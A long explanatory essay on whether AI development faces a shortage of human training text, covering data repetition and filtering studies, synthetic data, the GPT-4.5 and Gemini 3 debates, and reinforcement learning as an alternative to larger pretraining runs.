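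### Whose argument the results support

Hassabis's position fits the evidence best. He said that a developer needs a lot of real data before synthetic data is useful, and Kang and colleagues found that rewritten pages helped only when mixed with ordinary ones. His claim about unlimited data in mathematics and code has less direct support here, because the pretraining studies compared ways of writing text and did not compare checked text with unchecked text. That claim rests on the argument that answers in these fields are easy to check, and on the example of games, where he told Fridman the test is whether you win.

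The same point limits Amodei's comparison with AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go automatically determine who wins each game, but there are no comparable rules for judging most writing. Hassabis was more cautious when he made the comparison on Google DeepMind: The Podcast. He likened current models to the original AlphaGo, which built on human games, and thought it would be harder to build a system that discovered knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did.

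Amodei's suggestion of generating more text of the kind a developer already has can stretch the supply, to between 1.5 and 2 times its size in the experiment most like a real shortage. Generating text from scratch looks weaker, judging by the synthetic textbooks. Most of his bet therefore rests on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which can succeed without more text for pretraining.

None of these results contradicts the exhaustion claim, but they weaken its support for the constraint claim, because a developer that had used every good page could keep improving its models for a while with rewritten ones. Rewriting still requires human pages, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, plain rewriting brought little further benefit after 32 versions.

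Musk's remedy, having a model grade its own essays, has the least support. Self-grading can remove contradictions and improve the presentation, but it cannot find an error that the model's training text shares. Musk was right to ask how to tell a hallucinated answer from a real one, but self-grading does not solve that problem. If AI training had exhausted human knowledge in 2024, self-grading would have been a poor way to add to it.

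## Whether more can be learned from the same text

A developer that runs short of text can also try to make its models learn more from each page. Pretraining researchers at two of the largest laboratories have described data as limited without calling that a wall. In December 2025 Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Google's Gemini 3, described a shift from unlimited to limited data. He is also the second author of the Chinchilla paper, whose rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes enough fresh text is available.

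OpenAI's researchers had made a similar point in April 2025, in a filmed discussion with Altman about pretraining GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. Glenn Lockwood transcribed parts of it in his notes, *GPT 4.5*. One speaker said that compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but from GPT-4.5 onwards OpenAI was "much more data bound". The discussion also included a forecast that researchers would now be "stacking data efficiency wins", 10 per cent here and 20 per cent there, and a remark that it would be a little foolish to predict walls without a reason. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, adds a remark that the GPT design is spectacular at using data but that there is "a ceiling" to the depth of insight it can get from the data.

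This is better evidence for the constraint claim than anything the newspapers had in November 2024, because the speakers had run the training themselves. But their claim was narrower than some retellings. The speaker who called OpenAI data bound referred to "some aspects of the data", whereas Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* concluded that compute was no longer the primary bottleneck. In the same discussion, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted hardware that keeps a run going when some components fail. OpenAI seems to have been short of certain kinds of text while still limited by its hardware.

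### What a data limit changes

A shortage of text changes which training methods are worth using. Suppose a method doubles the compute spent on each token and makes the text as useful as 1.3 times as much text. A developer that has run out of new text should use the method, but one with unlimited text should not, because by the square-root rule the same extra compute could instead train a model 1.4 times larger on 1.4 times as much text. Since 2020, pretraining researchers have mostly studied how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, so they had little reason to look for such methods.

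Measured against people, language models have much room to improve. The GPT-4.5 team estimated that models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people, according to Weights & Biases. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast put the gap at close to a millionfold, estimating that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. These ratios are a rough guide, since people also learn by seeing and handling things, and nobody knows as many subjects and languages as a large model does. They still suggest that the amount of text needed to reach a given level of ability is not fixed.

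### Reading the text again

The simplest way to get more from a body of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, to measure what the extra passes are worth. They expressed the answer as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

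effective data = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, so four passes make R = 3. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before. The table shows the results.

| Passes over the text | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass, where fresh text = 1 |
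|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 15.8 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 times the unique text, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times. In their largest test, Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model for a single pass over 178 billion tokens and another of the same size for four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher, but loss changes slowly with data, so even a small gap reflects a larger difference in data. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, 0.5 per cent more loss at that model size corresponds to training on about 150 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion, which makes the four passes worth 3.4 times the unique text.

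Villalobos and colleagues had already counted repetition in their effective stock of text, at roughly the value of four passes. Going from there to the ceiling of 16 would multiply that stock by only 4.3, which would delay running out by less than two years if compute grows fivefold a year.

Repetition can also do harm. A model that sees the same text too often overfits: it memorises passages, so its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Researchers therefore measure loss on text they have kept out of training. OpenAI's team said that its best such text was its own internal code, which has never been online. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable settings to prevent it.

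Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters for as many as 16 passes. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count as fresh ones, but the model pays a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The new term at the end, with its fitted constant P, grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. In the fuller version, the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, so each pass adds a larger penalty than the one before, and eventually another pass makes the model worse.

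They then trained a model to each formula's specifications for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text, Muennighoff's gave 950 million and seven, and their own gave 2.2 billion and three. The models reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively (lower is better), so the extra compute was best used on a larger model with fewer passes.

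In September 2026, Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* directly compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as fresh text, but further passes lost value sooner than under Muennighoff's formula. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the repeats were worth on average half as much as fresh text after about five passes, compared with 25 under the formula. Five passes would then be worth about 3 times the unique text, rather than the formula's 4.5. The models were much smaller than Muennighoff's largest, so the lower figure may not hold at the frontier, but it comes from measured runs rather than a fitted curve.

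Repeating text does less harm to overtrained models. Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repetition depends almost entirely on the number of repeats multiplied by the parameters and divided by the unique tokens. For four passes, this quantity is 0.6 at 20 training tokens per parameter and 0.12 at 100. In their fit, the added loss at 100 is less than a fifth of that at 20. A company that overtrains its models will need all the text sooner, but it can also reread the text with less added loss. At 300 tokens per parameter, the half-value point came after about ten passes.

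The same quantity explains why researchers had disagreed over whether large models cope worse with repetition. They do when the amount of text is fixed. The best number of passes then fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the text grew along with the model. At a data wall the text is, by definition, fixed, so developers who keep enlarging their models should expect to gain less from repeating it.

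The order of the repeats matters too. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing out the same number of passes. Four well-spaced passes at 20 tokens per parameter raise the loss by about 0.01, according to Chai and Xiong's formula.

### Spending more compute on each token

Other methods try to prevent the memorising. The strongest results come from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about what a person takes in by adulthood, but set no limit on compute. Kim and Kotha later ran the megadoc experiment on rewritten text.

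With the usual settings, more compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the text made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual 0.1. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues, using their own measure, found that a setting of 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70 per cent.

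Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Three such models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns different features of the text, so together they miss less. The usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of the two methods combined, as the number and size of the models grow.

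Running a group of models takes a lot of computation, but the researchers trained one model of 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematics, a group trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

If the factor of 5.17 held for a frontier model, it would delay the end of the text supply by about two years, but it would require an enormous amount of compute. The smallest model in the regularised series had 150 million parameters and made 16 passes over its 200 million tokens. Scaling it in the same proportions to 100 trillion tokens, the central estimate of the distinct usable text on the web, would require 75 trillion parameters and about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than three times the scale that Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030. Approaching the factor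 of 5.17 would take even more compute, because it is the limit for infinitely many infinitely large models.

This counts against the constraint claim in its general form. Several of the papers on scarce data assume the claim without testing it. Lovelace and colleagues write that data has become the bottleneck, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls compute "effectively unbounded" because developers can always buy more chips or train for longer. Nobody has nearly enough compute to use these methods on the whole usable web. The claim is much more plausible for the small fields that both papers name, such as mathematics and code, where a large company easily has enough compute to train on all the good text, even in the most wasteful way. A company can therefore be short of data in mathematics and short of compute for everything else, which fits what the GPT-4.5 team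 said.

Diffusion language models for a while looked like another way around the problem. An ordinary model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it has the same prediction tasks on every pass through a text. A diffusion model fills in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and different tokens are hidden on each pass. In 2025 two groups reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the work of one group, Ni and colleagues, as finding that diffusion training got substantially more out of each unique token.

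Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models in these comparisons were trained with too little weight decay. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. The table shows the loss for models with 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

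With the usual weight decay they got the same result as the earlier groups, but with strong weight decay diffusion's advantage disappeared. The two columns are not quite on the same scale, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so 3.48 need not be worse than 3.42. Most of the apparent gain from diffusion came from avoiding overfitting, which ordinary models could also do with strong weight decay.

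Xu and colleagues did find some benefit in hiding tokens. They had ordinary models predict the next token twice, once from the clean text and once from a copy with tokens hidden at random. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, which they estimated was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it roughly doubled the computation at each step. The method makes sense only for a developer that can't get more text, and at the frontier it would gain about four months. The researchers also found, as Videau and colleagues did, that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones.

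### Choosing better text

Developers have always thrown away most of the text they collect, and they have become much better at choosing what to keep. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much better selection has contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025, and included each year's improvements in architecture and training method. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve a model.

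They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text, such as pairing a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each. Losses were not comparable because the training text differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, the better text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, as adding a score for the recipe to a score for the text accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in results.

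At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP calls for about 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection had more than that, so none of the 12-fold gain came from having more text. If the models stayed near that ratio, the gain measures how much better the later text was per token. By the square-root rule, 12 times the compute corresponds to 3.5 times the text and a model 3.5 times larger.

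The experiment was far below frontier scale, since Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han think that better text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn a great deal of mediocre material along with the good, than for small models, whose capacity is more limited. The tests may also overstate the advantage of the newer collections. If people build a filter by checking which pages raise scores on exam-like questions, some of the gain will come from a closer match to the exam.

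The ranking of data above models is also less secure than the two figures suggest. Patel and Han point out that much research on models was meant to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, rather than to save compute. A test that stops at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure that benefit.

Whether a better collection of the same size counts as more data depends on how much compute the developer has. Suppose 100 trillion tokens are available, and a filter keeps the best tenth, each token of which teaches as much as two average ones. Muennighoff's formula gives the value of each choice in trillions of average fresh tokens:

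| Training tokens the developer can afford | Filtered text, reread as needed | All the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 20 | 10 |
| 100 trillion | 155 (ten passes) | 100 |
| 400 trillion | 298 (40 passes) | 372 (four passes) |

For the two smaller budgets, filtering has the same effect as a larger supply of text. For the largest, it hurts, because a model learns less from 40 readings of the best pages than from four readings of everything. Filtering probably starts to hurt at a smaller budget than the formula suggests, since the formula leaves out overfitting. Patel and Han also object that strict filters force a large training run to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. They add that companies overtrain their models by up to a hundredfold, which further increases the need for text.

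Filtering does not refute the exhaustion claim, because it adds no pages. It did weaken the constraint claim while developers had more text than they had the compute to train on, but it weakens that claim less with each increase in compute. Widening the mixture of training data may help for longer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to scarce English text could have the effect of up to doubling the number of tokens, even on tests in ordinary language, and that filtering helped mainly where the original collection was noisy.

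Patel and Han did not test text written by models. They say they have no particular reason to expect its benefits to be limited, but that if they are, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, because a fixed set of pages can be improved only so far. They also pass on a suggestion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the past improvement in training text seems to have come from changing the mixture, training a model and seeing whether it improved, and that automated researchers could take over this trial and error.

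## Whether AI progress depends on ever larger pretraining runs

Filtering, repetition and rewriting can keep pretraining going when text is short. How much the shortage matters also depends on how much AI progress needs pretraining, and OpenAI changed its approach to this twice in two years. In February 2025 it released its largest pretrained model to a cool reception. Six months later it released a better model that had probably taken less computing to train. By September 2026 it was again announcing the largest training run in its history.

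### GPT-4.5 as evidence of a wall

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which its staff had called Orion, on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest model and attributes its improvement to more compute and data, along with changes to architecture and optimisation. It does not give the amounts of compute or data, but it compares the model's test scores, in per cent, with those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, and o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering.

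| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, so scale appears to have helped. But it lost to a small reasoning model on science, mathematics and software, which seems a poor return on a great deal of money. Fortune (2025) reported that the lack of a clear leap across the board led Gary Marcus to call the model "a nothing burger". In his post *Hot take*, Marcus wrote that GPT-4.5 still hallucinated and made stupid errors, that it barely beat the latest Claude on some measures, and that the similarly huge Grok 3 had not changed anything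 fundamental either. He concluded that the pure scaling of language models had hit a wall, as he had predicted.

When Altman announced that Orion would be GPT-4.5 and not GPT-5, Marcus inferred from the name that the model had never met the expectations set by scaling laws. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the opposite explanation in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He said OpenAI projects each model's performance from earlier ones, and that this one had performed as a 4.5 should. Asked whether returns were tailing off, he answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns."

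The name GPT-4.5 is weak evidence for either man. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so half a generation should mean about ten times more. Epoch AI separately estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 29 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which fits the name. But Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had probably set out to build GPT-5, which fits the reports of disappointment.

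How much improvement to expect from GPT-4.5 also depends on how one measures compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow argues that a comparison with GPT-4 should use "effective compute", which multiplies physical compute by the efficiency gains since GPT-4. The post assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years, so ten times the physical compute would amount to 160 times the effective compute. By that standard, GPT-4.5 had a generation's advantage over the original GPT-4. Most published comparisons were with GPT-4o, which already included some of those efficiency gains.

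None of this is strong evidence about data. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model given up to ten times more compute but no more text has only slightly higher loss than if its text had grown too. Even a severe shortage of text would therefore have barely raised GPT-4.5's overall loss, and outsiders could not have detected it from exam scores. Shortages in particular subjects, such as code, might be easier to detect.

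OpenAI also changed several things at once. It used new supervision techniques after pretraining, according to its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and trained on data derived from smaller models, according to the launch page. Chen's assurance is hard to check because OpenAI published neither the projection nor the loss that supposedly matched it. He also said that testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60 per cent of the time in everyday use and nearly 70 per cent in professional work, but the figures on the launch page are lower, ranging from 56.8 to 63.2 per cent.

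Bob McGrew, who was OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, saw the same results as a question of where to spend money. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes him as saying that o1 was better on most problems, which showed that pretraining was not "the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He added that pretraining was not dead, only on hold until reasoning caught up. This reading is more useful than the idea of a wall, because pretraining can deliver exactly the gains that the scaling laws predict and still be a poor use of money if something else returns more.

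### Gemini 3 and "no walls in sight"

Nine months later Google released Gemini 3, and Oriol Vinyals posted that its secret was better pretraining and better post-training. His post, reproduced by Kellogg (2025), disputed "the popular belief that scaling is over". He wrote that pretraining had delivered a drastic jump from version 2.5 to 3, as big as any his team had seen, and that there were "No walls in sight!" He described post-training as still a total greenfield.

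Vinyals said he had discussed that popular belief with Sutskever and Quoc Le in a talk at NeurIPS 2025. The conference had not yet taken place, so he presumably meant the prize session of December 2024, where Sutskever announced peak data. Vinyals, one of the three prize winners, was now offering a new model as evidence against a conclusion people had drawn from the talk.

His post contains no figure for compute, parameters or tokens, and outsiders made conflicting guesses about the model's size. The investor Tomasz Tunguz treated Gemini 3 as proof that the scaling laws still held and stated, without a source, that it has one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. Kellogg concluded that it was a much larger model. The thread he posted in relies on the pattern that, among models with public weights, bigger ones answer more factual questions correctly, and Gemini 3 answered very many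 correctly.

If Kellogg's guess is right, Gemini 3 is an ordinary case of scaling up. If Tunguz's guess is right, Gemini 3 is not a larger model, so it isn't evidence that larger models still bring the expected gains. Its improvement would have come from more or better text, better methods, or post-training, which would be evidence that a developer can improve a model without making it larger.

| | GPT-4.5 | Gemini 3 |
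|---|---|---|
| Developer on returns | "the same returns" (Chen) | A jump as big as any so far (Vinyals) |
| Compute disclosed | "Next order of magnitude", no total | None in Vinyals's post |
| Text disclosed | More than before, no total | None in Vinyals's post |
| Other changes | Architecture, optimisation, supervision, data from smaller models | Post-training, pretraining methods |
| Staff on the supply of data | "much more data bound" | A shift from unlimited to limited data |

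The developers' own accounts of the two models are nearly the same. In both cases, a senior researcher said that scaling was working, and someone who had worked on the pretraining said that data had become limited. Both statements can be true, because the forecasts may already have allowed for the shortage. The public nevertheless took GPT-4.5 as evidence of a wall and Google's model as evidence that the wall was gone. Much of that difference probably comes from post-training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the ability to reason before answering and had to publish its scores beside those of models that could. Google combined its new pretraining with reasoning in one product.

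Neither case proves the claim about returns. Marcus was right that GPT-4.5 fell short of what many people had hoped for from a far larger model. But he did not show that it had performed worse than scaling laws predicted, and the people who had the numbers denied that it had.

### A smaller run, then larger ones

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is evidence that AI can progress without ever larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

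According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it. New methods for training models to reason then made a proportional increase in post-training at least as useful as the same proportional increase in pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get equal performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the cost of the final run about ninefold. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the benchmark. The estimate also excludes the cost of experiments. OpenAI's projected research compute bill grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

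GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern in which the largest training runs did not reliably produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. This is about the best evidence that AI kept improving for a while without much larger pretraining.

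The slowdown in pretraining does not show that data was the constraint, because a shortage of chips explains much of it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Multiplying GPT-4's compute by 100 would take some 800,000 H100s for months, more chips than the company owned. OpenAI also needed its chips for customers and experiments, and Josh You thought that using around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible". By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens, which is less than the 75 to 100 trillion that Epoch AI's figures imply for distinct usable text.

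By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could multiply the compute used for reasoning post-training by ten every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it after eight months, and each further increase would require a larger total compute budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that growth in training compute would resume and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

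OpenAI's releases in 2026 are consistent with the forecast so far. The Next Web covered the April release in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. If that description is accurate, OpenAI got from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without pretraining a new model from scratch. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI saying the model came from the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying it was the company's first run on that many GPUs, and mentions plans for 400,000.

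The run's total compute cannot be calculated from the chip count alone, because OpenAI did not say how long the run took. If it lasted three months, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that went into pretraining, the 20:1 rule would call for about 51 trillion tokens, between half and two-thirds of the distinct usable text. Some of it certainly went elsewhere, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. Astra shows that OpenAI still found it worthwhile to make training runs bigger, but the company has not published how much of the money went on pretraining, the stage where text matters.

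### How a model improves without new human text

Reinforcement learning replaces the question "what did the person write next?" with "did this attempt work?" Take a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The developer gives the problem to the model, which writes out eight attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. Suppose two attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the program then adjusts the parameters according to

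weight of an attempt = its score − the average score.

The two successful attempts each get a weight of +0.75, which makes every token in them more likely, and the six failures each get −0.25, which makes their tokens less likely. The problem and its answer are perhaps a hundred tokens of human writing. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, and it can attempt the same problem thousands of times.

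Sutskever gave much the same account to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, and stressed how slow reinforcement learning is. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until the result is graded. A single pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In pretraining, by contrast, 10,000 tokens of text supply 10,000 correct answers. Reinforcement learning therefore uses a lot of compute and little text, which suits a developer with plenty of chips but no new text. Sutskever said that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies were by then spending more compute on it than on pretraining.

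Sutskever expected developers to speed up the learning with value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for checkmate. In his view, developers could reach the same abilities without value functions, but more slowly.

Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses after training, when it answers questions. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, because each written line makes the next step easy. Writing out its working helps a language model in a similar way, since it uses every token it has written to predict the next. Computing rises with the number of tokens, so a 10,000-token solution takes roughly 100 times as much as a 100-token answer, and the user or the company pays for it again with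 every question. Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute support each other, because the training rewards working that leads to right answers. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the solution to the reasoning problem as training with reinforcement learning and letting the model write things down.

The table of GPT-4.5's scores shows that reasoning helps with mathematics but does not replace factual knowledge. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3 per cent on mathematics against GPT-4.5's 36.7, but 15 per cent on short factual questions against GPT-4.5's 62.5. Human text is still the easiest source of facts. A model cannot work out a birthday it never learned, although it can look one up if it has a search tool.

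### Tasks, scores and a capable starting model

A model that guessed at random on AIME would be right once in a thousand tries. Its chance of getting at least one success in eight attempts would be

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8 per cent.

In the other 99.2 per cent of cases, all eight scores and their average are 0, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. In the rare case of a hit, training would reinforce whatever faulty reasoning came before the lucky guess. A model that solves the problem a quarter of the time has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Chen made this point when he told Kantrowitz that a model cannot "just learn reasoning from scratch" and needs knowledge to build on. Developers therefore still need pretraining, though reinforcement learning changes how much.

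A task also stops being useful for training once the model masters it. If all eight attempts succeed, the average is 1 and the weights are again 0, so the developer has to find a harder task. Sutskever says all the companies have teams that only build new RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring programs that models train in. Epoch AI says a shortage of these environments or of good pretraining text could stop training compute from growing. People still have to design most environments or check that the scoring works. A developer that turns to RL because it lacks text may therefore run short of tasks, though people can make new tasks to order and can't do the same for another internet's worth of text.

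Scoring is the hardest of the three to extend because programs can check only a few kinds of answer. In a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Patel that his one bit of fundamental doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was still almost certain that a reliable path existed, because he already saw skills carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

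### Whether the newer methods will run out too

Amodei and Sutskever disagree about how far that carrying-over goes, and the disagreement has little to do with text.

In November 2025, Sutskever gave the example of two programming students. One practises for contests for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only more so. He suspects that companies unintentionally model their RL tasks on the tests they want to do well on at release. Together with poor generalisation, this would explain why a model can excel on a hard benchmark but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

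From this he concluded that an age of scaling, which he dated roughly from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", continuing to improve without becoming what researchers are looking for. He forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. This is closer to the halt claim than anything he said at NeurIPS, but the limit he had in mind was the models' poor generalisation, and he expected new ideas to overcome it. He did not think those ideas would need the largest computers. The experiments that produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used no more than 64 GPUs of 2017.

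Amodei in effect replies that pretraining once looked just as narrow. He recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 largely on fiction, and that getting better at fiction did not make it much better at other text. Broad generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the web. He thinks RL is at the same stage, having begun with mathematics contests and moved on to code and then many other tasks. He also said that pretraining was still giving Anthropic gains, and that RL showed "the same scaling", with scores rising linearly with the logarithm of training time.

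With a log-linear return, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the training by the same factor. If ten times the training adds ten points, the next ten points take a hundred times the original training and the ten after that a thousand. The same is true of pretraining, so Amodei's comparison holds, but it means that RL is a second method that needs exponentially more training for steady gains. Patel objected that no one had published a scaling law for RL comparable to those for pretraining. Amodei cited other companies' results on mathematics contests and Anthropic's own on a wider range of tasks, but gave no figures for Anthropic's results.

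He had been less sure in public half a year earlier. In a podcast released on 30 July 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave a "20 or 25% chance" that models would stop getting better at some point in the next two years. He said the cause might be the availability of data or compute, or something nobody understood. In the same conversation he said that he saw nothing blocking further scaling and no diminishing returns at Anthropic. The two statements are compatible, and the first is the closest that anyone disputing the data wall came to putting a number on the claim that progress would halt. Models have kept improving in the fourteen months since, but the forecast period runs until July 2027.

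Two pioneers of reinforcement learning, David Silver and Richard Sutton, argued in 2025 for going further and having AI systems learn chiefly from their own experience. But Sutton also objects to the companies' present approach. Patel, who had interviewed him, put a possible version of his objection to Amodei, that a system with the core of human learning would not need purpose-built environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. On this view, having to make so many tasks suggests that developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to produce general ability, just as nobody pretrains on a document for the sake of that one document.

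Marcus was not claiming in February 2025 that AI progress as a whole would halt, either. He predicted that OpenAI would turn to inference-time compute and large amounts of synthetic data, which he thought worked better in half-closed fields such as mathematics and code than in the open world. That was a good forecast of what the companies did. He also wrote that "the death of pure scaling is not the death of AI" and that human-level AI would probably arrive some day, perhaps with the help of neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

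### Progress since the first reports of a wall

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rose from about 143 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the month of Sutskever's talk, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year. The best score would have stayed nearly flat if progress had stopped when pretraining text supposedly peaked. GPT-4.5 solved about a third of a set of contest problems meant for secondary-school pupils, while OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

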